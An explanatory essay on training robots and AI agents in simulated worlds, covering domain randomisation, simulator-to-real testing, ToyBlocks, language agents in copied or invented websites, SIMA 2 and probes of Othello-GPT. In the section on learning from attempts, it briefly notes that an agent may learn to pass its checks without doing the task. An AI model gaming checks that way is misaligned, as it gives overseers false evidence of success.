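For the hand, the block's size varied by up to 5% either way, friction by 30% and masses by 50%. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its usual value, and gravity changed slightly in strength and direction. The program also varied the colours, lighting and camera positions in the images used to train the vision system. It added noise and delays, and gave the block small random pushes to stand in for unmodelled forces.

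Let λ be a list of all these settings and J(π, λ) the expected return of policy π in the simulator with those settings. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest J(π, λ₀) in one simulator. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average,

E[J(π, λ)], with λ drawn from the chosen ranges.

Even if the real robot behaves like one of the simulators in those ranges, a policy with a high average success rate across the simulators may still fail on it. For example, a policy that works in 90% of the simulators may fail in all those where the block is slippery, and the real block may be slippery.

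A policy can cope with varied draws by being cautious or by adapting. Suppose two fingers hold a block of mass m between them. To keep it from slipping, each must press with a force of at least mg / (2μ), where g is the strength of gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. A block of 100 grams with μ = 0.5 needs about 1 newton. If the mass may be as high as 150 grams and μ as low as 0.35, the worst case needs 2.1 newtons. A cautious policy always presses that hard, so it holds every block in the range. An adaptive policy starts gently and presses harder if the block slips, which requires some memory of what has just happened.

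OpenAI's policy had such a memory. After the policy had spent five seconds with a simulated block, the researchers could tell from the network's internal state, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy with memory made a median of 13 successful turns in a row, while two versions without it made 3 and 3.5. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned the simulated task equally well, so memory probably helped by letting the policy adapt to its particular block and hand.

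Domain randomisation fails if its ranges leave out something important. The researchers also tried a sphere and never got more than a few turns in a row. They suspected that they should have varied the settings for rolling, or that a rolling object was more sensitive to flaws such as the screw holes. Varying the friction coefficient cannot simulate a screw hole, though the random pushes may prepare a policy for some of its effects.

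Ranges can also be too wide. If μ can be as low as 0.05, the cautious grip above needs 14.7 newtons, which might crush something fragile. The policy may also become too cautious to act. OpenAI's hand earned 5 points for each target it reached and lost 20 for dropping the block. Ignoring the smaller rewards and any later targets, an attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of 5p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Suppose the ranges include so many slippery blocks that even the best technique works only 70% of the time, and the policy can't distinguish slippery blocks from the others. Its best option is then to keep still, and it will do the same on the real robot, even if the real block is easy to turn.

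In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) adjusted the ranges of the simulator's properties according to the policy's performance. Training began in a single simulator that matched measurements of the robot. The program then repeatedly fixed one property at the edge of its current range, such as the lowest friction so far, drew the other properties at random from their ranges and recorded how well the policy did. It widened the range when the average result at that edge rose above an upper threshold and narrowed it when the average fell below a lower threshold. This keeps the range from growing much faster than the policy's skill.

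The method used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train a policy that enabled a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Standard software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to handle the cube, which was the hard part. In some experiments, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces.

Domain randomisation is still in use. *DexMani* (2026), a project on rotating objects in a robot hand, varies colours, light, camera positions and sensor noise during training and then runs the policy on hardware without further training.

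### Measuring the robot instead

Another approach is to fit the simulator to measurements of the robot. Akkaya and colleagues sent the same series of commands to the real hand and the simulated one while both moved freely, and recorded the positions of the joints. They then adjusted the simulator's settings to minimise the root mean square error,

√( (1/T) Σ (real position − simulated position)² ),

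where the sum runs over T measurements. Adjusting numbers was not enough, because part of the model had the wrong structure. In the old simulator, two coupled joints of each finger always moved by roughly the same amount, but in the real hand one bent before the other. The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this. The better model improved performance significantly.

Fitting works only for what someone has measured. Measurements of a hand moving freely don't show how its fingertips grip a block, and a repair can change the robot after it has been measured. Randomisation can cover some of this uncertainty, but it makes training slower. The two methods work well together. Both OpenAI teams measured what they could, then varied many settings around the measured values. In terms of the simulation lemma, fitting reduces the error in the transitions, while randomisation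 is meant to produce a policy that such errors harm less.

Researchers can also withhold observations that the simulator gets wrong. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not let the policy use the hand's touch sensors because they could not simulate the readings well. *DexMani* reduces touch to whether a finger is touching the object, so its simulator does not have to predict the exact reading. Both approaches leave less to simulate, but the policy loses information that might have been useful.

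### Simulated scores and real ones for the same hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues counted how many targets in a row the hand reached before it dropped the object or spent 80 seconds on one target, up to a maximum of 50. For each version of the task, they ran 100 trials in simulation and 10 on the robot.

| Task | Mean in simulation | Mean on hardware | Median in simulation | Median on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
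| Block, with motion capture | 43.4 | 18.8 | 50 | 13 |
| Block, with motion capture and a locked wrist joint | 44.2 | 26.4 | 50 | 28.5 |
| Block, with ordinary cameras | 30.0 | 15.2 | 33 | 11.5 |
| Octagonal prism, with motion capture | 29.0 | 7.8 | 30 | 5 |

The four means rank in the same order in simulation and on hardware, so the simulator was a fair guide to which version was harder, but it predicted the physical hand's performance poorly. The hardware mean was 60% of the simulated mean with the locked wrist but only 27% for the prism, so no single correction would have turned the simulated scores into real ones.

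The simulator also gave almost no sign that locking the wrist would help. The researchers tried this because the real hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down. With the wrist locked, the mean score rose from 18.8 to 26.4. Ten trials are too few to be sure of the size of this improvement, since the unlocked hand's individual scores ranged from 1 to 50. The robot also kept breaking, and repairs often changed it between sets of trials.

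The researchers controlled for such changes when they tested the value of randomisation. They trained five policies, four of them with some or all of the variation left out, and alternated between them on the same robot. The policy trained with everything had a median of 13 turns. Leaving out the noise in its observations reduced this to 8.5. Leaving out either the varied physics or the added effects, such as delays and random pushes, reduced it to 2, and the policy trained with no variation had a median of 0.

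Yet policies learned faster in the plain simulator, where they needed about 3 years of simulated experience to reach a level of performance that took about 100 years with full randomisation. Two policies can therefore score equally well in the simulators they trained in but perform very differently on the robot.

### Testing the simulator

Researchers can check how far to trust a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real robots. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that generates simulated scenes, explains two common measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 when the simulated scores rise in a straight line with the real ones. The mean maximum rank violation is based on pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, researchers find the largest difference in real scores among the misordered pairs that include it, then average these differences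 over all policies.

Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 80% of the time on a real robot, and 20%, 40% and 70% of the time in simulation. Then r is 1 and the rank violation is 0, although every simulated score is 10 percentage points too low. If the simulated scores are instead 45%, 40% and 70%, the first two policies are in the wrong order. The rank violation is then (20 + 20 + 0) / 3, or about 13 points, but r is still 0.84. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the simulator gives the right success rates, or even the right order.

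*DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in simulation and compared three policies on each of two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success, except for one policy that did badly in both simulation and reality. A lab could use this simulator to choose among its policies, but it would have to run the real robot to find out how often the chosen one works.

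Three policies are very few for such a test. A simulator that ordered them at random would get the order right one time in six, and three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.98 or more about one time in sixteen. Luck is less likely here because both tasks gave the same result. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.91 with four policies on three tasks, and *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight policies in a simulator that is a neural network.

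Predicting how well one policy will do from object to object seems to be harder. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) paired simulated and real trials of a single policy that picked up various objects. The average correlation was 0.72, so the simulated scores accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (0.72² ≈ 0.52). In another experiment it was 0.59, so they accounted for about a third.

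Even so, with the correlation of 0.72, using the simulator required over 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on the robot alone. The method uses the matched trials to estimate how far off the simulated scores are, then corrects the average of many further simulated trials by that amount. This lets researchers use an inaccurate simulator, as long as they keep checking it against some real trials.

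### ToyBlocks

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has tried two ways of making simulations more useful for robots, one of which is to make them more varied. Its MolmoSpaces collection has over 230,000 indoor scenes. Ranjay Krishna, who leads the team, says the reality gap shrinks as the variety of environments, objects and camera conditions increases, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*.

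The other approach is to simulate very little and do it well. In November 2026, Ai2's *ToyBlocks* announced an open simulation of a robot arm and some blocks on a table, the first of a planned series of small worlds for studying how robots learn. Ai2 argues that nobody can accurately model every object in an open-ended setting, but that a simulated arm and blocks can behave very much like the physical ones. SHRDLU also used a table of blocks half a century earlier, but here the robot has to find the blocks in camera images and can drop them. Some blocks have letters or pictures on their faces, so the robot may also have to turn one over to check for the letter it needs.

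A program generates the tasks. Each goal is a formal description of which block should be on which, and which way its faces should point. The robot's short skills come partly from motion planning, which calculates a path for the arm, and partly from reinforcement learning, which teaches it to push or flip a block without picking it up. While creating these skills, the program can use each block's exact position, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

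A planner then chooses a sequence of skills that reaches the goal, the simulator carries it out, and the program records the result as a demonstration for other models to imitate. The simulator renders the camera images afterwards, so it can show the same movements under different lighting and against different backgrounds. Nobody has to steer the arm by hand, and one graphics processor can generate demonstrations up to 24 times as fast as a real robot could perform them.

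WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026), a Dutch news report, puts the first release at 85,336 demonstrations, or almost 1,600 hours of robot work. PyTorchKR's *ToyBlocks* (2026) notes that the dataset's own documentation adds up to 83,496. It also describes the data as biased, because Ai2 released only successful runs and cut the failed attempts out of them. Difficult starting positions are therefore underrepresented, and a model that imitates these runs won't see how to recover from a mistake.

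The main use of ToyBlocks is to test different kinds of generalisation separately. Researchers can train a model with blocks on the left side of the table and test it on the right, or train it on towers of two and five blocks and test it on towers of three and four. They can also hold back certain blocks from training, or start with the letters hidden. *ToyBlocks brings controlled baselines to robot learning* (O'Shei, 2026) adds a test of familiar actions in an unfamiliar order. If a model fails only when the blocks are on the right, it has probably learned the skill only for certain positions, and unfamiliar letters don't explain the failure.

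Ai2 tried three well-known robot models, ManiFlow, π0.5 and MolmoAct 2. WATTBA reports that they did badly on tests such as the change of side and the new tower heights, although they had already trained on large amounts of other data. Ai2 improved the results but considers the problem far from solved.

ToyBlocks also separates planning from movement. ManiFlow-TB, a model released with it, completed 54% to 59% of 128 simulated trials with three blocks when it received a correct plan, so the failures were in movement. The figure varies because the simulator doesn't run exactly the same way each time, which makes ToyBlocks less repeatable than a grid. When Claude Opus 5.5 did the planning, it solved all 30 ordinary stacking puzzles. It then had to find and spell three-letter words, or report that a letter was missing, which was the case in half the set-ups. It got 24% right with the standard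 descriptions of the robot's skills, 36% with a human expert's descriptions and 63% with descriptions it had written itself. If these scores cover all the set-ups, always reporting a missing letter would have scored about 50%.

Ai2 checked some results on a physical arm, using models trained only in the simulation. Single skills such as picking up, putting down and flipping a block worked in 81% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, so on average there was almost no reality gap. For a whole task, a planning model chose each skill and ManiFlow carried it out. Together they spelled the right word in 15 of 30 real trials (50%), compared with 55.5% of simulated ones.

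Thirty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* uses an exact statistical method to show that 90% success in 70 runs is compatible with a true rate from 80.5% to 95.9%. By the same method, 15 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 69%. The true reality gap on this task could therefore be zero, or more than 20 points. The real trials also used the easiest version of the task, with every letter upright and in view, so the arm never had to turn a block over to see its letter.

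## Training language agents in invented worlds

A language agent writes commands, clicks on web pages and calls other programs, so friction and slack motors don't affect it. Its target environment is the software that people use every day. Its practice worlds can therefore consist entirely of text and code, and researchers can make them in large numbers. The equivalent of the reality gap is the difference between the agent's success on a practice website and its success on the live one.

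### Learning from eight attempts

A task world for a language agent needs a task, some tools and a program that checks the result. In a mock shop, the task might be to buy a steel kettle for under £30, and the tools might let the agent search, open a product page and place an order. The agent reads a page and writes an action, and repeats this until it buys something or runs out of steps. The program compares the order with the task and gives a reward of 10 if they match and 0 if they don't.

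The model makes several attempts at the same task, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, use a method called GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training adjusts the network to make every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. Limits on the size of the adjustment keep the model close to its previous version. A pointless click in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a good one, but pointless clicks also occur in failed attempts, so their effects should largely cancel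 out over many attempts. Liu and colleagues used 16 tasks for each update in one of their worlds and made 150 updates, for a total of 19,200 attempts at eight per task.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. The method can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. When a model never succeeds, researchers often have it imitate successful examples first. Some projects use imitation throughout. A stronger model attempts the tasks, a checker discards the bad runs, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the rest. Both methods depend heavily on the checker, because an agent may learn to pass its checks without doing the task.

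### Hand-written, copied and simulated worlds

In a hand-written world, programmers decide what every action does. WebShop is a text-based online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a description. In Sokoban, an old puzzle game, the player pushes a box across a grid to a target and can easily get it permanently stuck against a wall. ALFWorld is a house where the agent types commands such as "open fridge". SciWorld uses similar commands in a laboratory, but it has more of them, and its experiments take several stages.

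Other developers copy real software, such as an email program or a booking site, and fill the copy with invented data. As in the mock shop, they can check the database to see what the agent did.

A world model can also generate the environment's replies as text or images. Nobody has to program each environment, so one model can stand in for thousands of them, though its rules may change gradually.

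### Gains in one world, losses in the others

Liu and colleagues, who did the work at Meta, trained a small language model in one hand-written world at a time and tested it in the other three. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so for their fullest comparison they started from a version that had already imitated runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds. These are the percentages of tasks that the models completed:

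| Training world | Tested in ALFWorld | Tested in WebShop | Tested in Sokoban | Tested in SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every model got much better in the world it trained in and worse in the other three. When Liu and colleagues report that one world leads to better generalisation than another, they mean that training there reduces performance in the other worlds by less. On average, a model lost 2.2 percentage points in the other worlds after training in SciWorld, 3.7 after Sokoban, 4.7 after WebShop and 6.7 after ALFWorld.

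The imitation stage reduced the loss of skill in WebShop but not in Sokoban, which the imitated runs did not include. Training in Sokoban cut the WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.0% without the imitation stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. Training in ALFWorld slightly raised the Sokoban score, from 12.5% to 14.0%, without the imitation stage, but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.8% with it.

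Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training worlds that would explain the different losses, and settled on two. The richness of state information is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measured by counting characters. Planning complexity is the length and difficulty of the plan a task requires. To estimate it, they ran the model that had done the imitation on tasks in each world, stopped each attempt after 50 steps, and averaged the lengths of the attempts, counting failures as 50.

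| Training world | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both properties and did the least damage. WebShop requires little planning, and ALFWorld gives the agent little to read. The pattern is plausible, but four worlds are little evidence for two causes, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

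Both measures are also rough. A failure counts as 50 steps, so the number of steps depends largely on how often the model fails, and it ranks the four worlds in the same order as the starting model's failure rates. "Planning complexity" may therefore just mean difficulty. The number of characters depends on how the state is described. Liu and colleagues described Sokoban by listing the coordinates of the walls and the box, because training had made no real progress when they described the puzzle as a grid of symbols. A shorter description would have made the same puzzle count as a less rich world.

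The damage might also depend on how much a model has learned, since ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest losses. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained in Sokoban for twice as long, which raised the gain there to 68 points, compared with 61 in ALFWorld. The Sokoban model still scored higher in WebShop than the ALFWorld model (36.9% against 30.5%), but its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, about the same as the ALFWorld model's 10.0%. The amount of training therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the difference.

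The best evidence that richness matters comes from an experiment that changed it directly. In half of the training attempts, the researchers added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, without changing the task. With the added text, the model trained in WebShop completed 25.8% of tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without it. The starting model completed 21.9%, and this was the only case in this set of experiments where training in one world improved the score in another.

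Oddly, though, the extra text helped most in WebShop, where the pages were already long. Measured over all the other worlds together, the improvement was 33% for WebShop, 7% for ALFWorld and 6% for Sokoban. If the amount of information were what mattered, ALFWorld should have benefited more. Perhaps the extra text teaches an agent to ignore what doesn't matter, and a small amount is enough as long as it keeps changing. Domain randomisation teaches robots something similar by varying the colours and lighting.

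Written reasoning made an even bigger difference. Liu and colleagues also trained models to act without first reasoning in words. In ALFWorld, such a model still gained 51 points, compared with 61 for the model that reasoned. In WebShop, it completed 1.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5%. Testing the two models only in ALFWorld would have greatly understated the difference between them.

### How much realism helps

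This study gives little support for the idea that a realistic training world better prepares an agent for other realistic worlds. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve opening, carrying and using ordinary objects, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training in a shop or a box-pushing puzzle did, at least when all of them trained for the same number of updates. Similar commands may do harm if habits learned in ALFWorld's house are wrong in SciWorld's laboratory.

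But the study tested only realism of subject matter. ALFWorld is about a house, but it doesn't reproduce any particular house or robot, and none of the worlds was a copy of another. A world can resemble its target in a more useful way if the same actions lead to the same results in both. Bisimulation requires this kind of match but doesn't require the two to look alike.

### Practising on a copy of the website

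A developer who knows which website an agent will use can build a copy of that site. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft did this for agents that operate a web browser from screenshots. People first recorded themselves using the original site. A coding agent turned the recordings into a specification and then into a working copy with its own database. Early versions usually had buttons that did nothing and missing cases, so people reviewed the copy and sent it back for repair, typically three to five times.

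The team built six such sites, including an email program, a calendar and a marketplace. The inbox belongs to an employee of a small IT firm, whose messages, meetings and colleagues are consistent with one another. An agent can practise sending emails and making bookings on these sites, which would be reckless for a half-trained model to do on live ones.

To check a task that changes the database, the program compares the database row by row before and after the run. A language model then judges whether the run made the changes the task required and no others. If the task was to move a meeting to Friday and the agent also deleted another meeting, the comparison shows the deleted row and the run fails. For a question that changes nothing, the program compares the agent's reply with an answer worked out in advance. To pass, a run must also be reasonably efficient, and the agent must ask the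 user before taking any irreversible step the user has not approved.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and smaller models learned to imitate the runs that passed. On new tasks in the six copied sites, the middle-sized model, Fara1.5-9B, succeeded 71.8% of the time, close to GPT-5.4's 79.4%. Microsoft's previous model, trained only on the open internet, succeeded 18.8% of the time, but it was also older, so the copies may not account for the whole difference. The tests used the same sites as the training, so they measure generalisation to new tasks but not transfer to the live web.

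For that, Awadallah and colleagues copied four more sites: Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub. They trained one model on a small number of runs from unrelated websites, and another on the same runs plus runs in the four copies. Both then attempted tasks on the live sites:

| Live website | Success without the copies | Success with the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
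| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The model trained on the copies did better on every site, even though the live sites had different layouts, advertisements and delays, so the copies evidently didn't need to be perfect. Awadallah and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the copies were reasonably faithful.

Faithfulness is only one possible reason for the improvement, because the second model also had more training data. Some of the ten points might have come from extra browser practice of any kind. A better comparison would give the first model an equal number of extra runs from unrelated sites. Fara1.5-9B, which was trained on the full collection of data, scored 89.8% on the same four sites, which hints that general practice matters. Most of that collection came from runs on live websites, and only about 13% came from copied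 ones. The experiment shows that practice on a copy carries over to the live site, but not how much of the benefit depends on copying that particular site.

### Searching an invented internet

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training can transfer from worlds whose facts are entirely invented. The Qwen team used their learned simulator as a search engine. They prepared 1,000 fictional settings, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent invented facts. One setting describes the smartphone market of 2029, with real brands but fictional models. The agent gets a question, enters searches, and reads results and web pages that the simulator generates to fit the setting. Each question has an answer computed from the database, so a program can score the agent's reply.

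An agent trained in a fictional world cannot answer from what it read in its original training, so it has to search. It is also less likely to pick up false beliefs than an agent trained in a simulation of the real internet, because that simulation would produce convincing errors about real things.

After this training, the agents took WideSearch, a test in which they gather facts from the real web and enter them in a table. The score for individual entries, which reflects both how many entries are right and how many are missing, rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for a model with 35 billion parameters. A model with 397 billion parameters improved less, from 70.1 to 74.0. When the smaller model was trained with a live search engine instead, it reached 45.6 in the same number of steps, less than the 50.3 it reached with the invented internet.

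The two training environments differed in their search results as well as their facts. The team had instructed the simulator to write search results that hinted at the answer without giving it away, so the agent had to open the pages. During training, the average number of times the agent opened a page per attempt rose from 2.5 to 4.0. With the live search engine it fell to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. WideSearch rewards complete tables, so an agent that opens more pages has an advantage. Testing whether the invented facts themselves helped would require training an agent on invented facts with ordinary search results, or on real facts with search results that withhold the answers.

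Another of the team's experiments suggests that much of the improvement came from the deliberate difficulties. The team simulated office tools such as file systems and databases, and trained an agent with and without added problems, such as occasional errors and incomplete replies. On one test of real tools, the agent scored 32.4% before training, 31.5% after training in the plain simulation and 36.1% after training in the difficult one. On another, the scores were 21.5%, 24.6% and 33.8%. The same model produced both simulations, so better imitation of the tools does not explain the large improvement on the second test. However, the instructions for the difficult version also described the hidden state of the environment in more detail, which may have made its replies more consistent.

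The simulator wasn't very good at imitating real search results. When the team compared its predictions with what real environments had returned, search was the worst of seven areas for every model they tested, and their best simulator scored 37.8 out of 100. Much of the error is probably factual, since nobody can predict the contents of a web page that changes every day. An invented world has no such facts to get wrong, but its simulator still has to imitate how searching works, for example by returning vague results for a vague query.

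In another experiment, the quality of the simulator did matter. The team had the simulator invent about 4,000 environments in the style of OpenClaw, a program that lets an agent handle a user's email, files and calendar. Training in these environments raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When an ordinary language model simulated the environments instead, the agent hardly improved, scoring 66.7 and 47.8.

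A model can also learn by predicting how its environment will respond. The Qwen team trained one to predict the replies of terminals, websites and other software, without letting it act, and its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2. Unlike the actions that Liu and colleagues trained, these predictions improved in every type of environment. Even a model that practised only on terminal output got better at predicting the replies of search engines, coding tools and other programs. Knowledge of what an action will do may transfer more easily than a habit of choosing certain actions, though the comparison is loose because the two projects used very different models.

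Microsoft and the Qwen team tested their own systems in all these experiments, although other groups created the live-web tests. Microsoft has released the Fara-1.5 models, so outsiders can check how well they use real websites. To check the claim about transfer, outsiders would also need the four copied sites and would have to repeat the training with and without them. The idea of fictional search worlds has some outside support. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a separate project called LiteResearcher also trained search agents in virtual worlds and found that the training carried over to real searches.

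### Unseen games and generated places

Text worlds don't require an agent to see or move. SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a simulated keyboard and mouse, with no hidden information from the game. It is a version of the company's Gemini model trained mostly on recordings of people playing. The paper *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists three research worlds and seven commercial games, such as Valheim and Goat Simulator 3, as training environments.

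The team then measured the agent's success in two games it had not trained on: ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, where it attempted 50 tasks with 15 different starting worlds for each. They conclude that it generalises robustly to new environments and comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor. However, Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft, and the team chose the game partly to see whether such knowledge helps. Much less had been written about ASKA, which only became available in June 2024. Even ASKA shares many activities with the training games, such as gathering wood, using menus and building, so it tests these skills with new rules and visuals.

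The agent also entered worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that turns a description or a starting image into a scene, such as a street or a forest, that responds to the keyboard and mouse. The scenes look like photographs, and because they are new, an agent can't have memorised them. The SIMA Team describe what the agent did in these worlds but give no success rate. Success is also harder to define here than in a copied website, where one can check the database. A generated forest has no list of objects, so a person or another model has to judge from the pictures whether the agent reached the right tree.

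In a further experiment, one Gemini model proposed tasks in an unfamiliar world, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored the attempts, which then served as training data. The team report that the agent learned new skills this way without human demonstrations, including in worlds from Genie 3. This removes the need to write tasks and checkers by hand. However, the models that set, attempt and score the tasks are closely related, so they may share mistakes that nobody else notices.

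Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, found the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had failed. He was open-minded about its use for robots but warned that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. eWeek's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 Brings Gemini Into 3D Games* reports that only selected academics and developers have access to the agent.

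### Thirty hours on an island

Unlike the agents described so far, the 13 agents in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) had no tasks to practise. The researchers, who worked at MIT, left each agent on a simulated island for thirty hours. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The island has platforms of various heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent receives a text description of every object and can walk, jump, and pick up, put down or throw things.

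Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its conversation history. It kept only the files it had written, including a diary and a list of things it had learned. The researchers did not train the model during the experiment, so anything it learned had to be in those files.

The agents climbed, built towers, arranged the cubes into pictures and made up versions of bowling and basketball. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behavior has the outward signs of play. One of the agents' instruction files gave them some encouragement by describing them as naturally curious and easily bored. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* cites a cognitive scientist at Berkeley who was impressed but thought the work did not establish that the models were playing.

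The agents learned something, whether or not their earlier activity was play. Each later had one hour on a fresh copy of the island with a definite goal, and 13 new agents with empty files got the same goals. One goal was to put as many objects as possible on the Spire, the island's highest point. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects there, and the new ones 3.5. Another goal was to build towers five blocks high. Eight experienced agents and two new ones built more than two such towers. When the goal was to build a single tower as tall as possible, the two groups did about equally well, perhaps because an hour was long enough for the new agents to learn how.

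To find out what made the difference, the researchers edited the files of three agents. The twelve cubes are enough for two towers of five, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. Agent 2 had discovered this and built six towers on average. The researchers deleted every mention of the trick from its files and ran the edited agent and the original five times each on every goal. The edited agent built only two towers, and its results on the other three goals did not change. Since nothing else about the agent differed, the missing notes must have caused the drop.

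Agent 1's deleted notes explained how to throw a block higher by releasing it mid-jump. Six agents had discovered this technique, which the designers hadn't known was possible. Without the notes, Agent 1 took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire from below, compared with one minute before. But it put more objects on the Spire when that was the goal, probably because it went back to carrying them up, which is slower but more reliable.

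Agent 7 mistakenly wrote in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and that throwing them was better. When the researchers deleted this, the agent built taller towers. When an agent learns by writing notes, one wrong sentence can therefore hold it back for hours, especially if the sentence discourages it from trying again.

These edits are convincing evidence that the agents learned about the island and stored what they learned in their files, but not that they became better at exploring or building in general. The final tests took place on the island where the agents had spent thirty hours, and their notes were about that island, including the coordinates of the route up the Spire. The experienced agents resemble a CoinRun agent tested on its training levels, except that their goals were new.

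Researchers could test transfer by sending the experienced agents to a different island, together with new agents that had never seen either island. The experienced agents' general habits, such as changing one thing at a time and writing down the result, might well help them, but their notes might not. If rocks on the second island didn't produce cubes, Agent 2 could waste part of its hour throwing one.

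The new agents had no preparation, so the experiment also can't show that free exploration prepares agents better than practice does. Testing that would require a third group that spends thirty hours on assigned tasks, preferably not the ones in the final test.

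## Worlds with known rules as a check on what a network has learned

The island agents kept what they had learned in files, so the researchers could read it, delete a sentence and see what changed. A trained network stores what it has learned in its parameters, which nobody can simply read. But if researchers wrote the rules of the world that produced the training data, they know what there was to learn. They can check whether the network learned those rules or a shortcut that predicts the same data equally well.

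To check what a network has learned, researchers run the toy world and record long sequences of events, such as the moves of a game. They train the network to predict the next event from the earlier ones, without giving it the rules. Then they examine the network's internal activity or give the network a new task that requires the rules.

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a network has learned the rules of its world, so researchers can't rely on it alone. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant of Connect 4 with seven columns of 1,000 squares each, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

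### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs on the board, and a single move can change many of those colours.

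The researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small network similar to those used in today's language models, to continue lists of moves. Each game was like a sentence made from 60 possible words, one for each square except the central four, which hold discs from the start. The researchers did not tell the network that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5, or that discs have colours.

One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

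Next, the researchers looked for the board inside the network. After each move, each of the network's eight layers holds 512 numbers. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that learns to work out a fact about the world from these numbers alone. Here, each probe had to tell whether a particular square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which only add up the numbers with fixed weights, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complicated probe, a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time when it used the numbers from the seventh layer.

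A probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, so its success alone would be little evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board. To check this, the researchers also trained probes on a network with random parameters, and these probes were wrong at least 25% of the time. The trained network therefore seems to do most of the computation needed to track the board.

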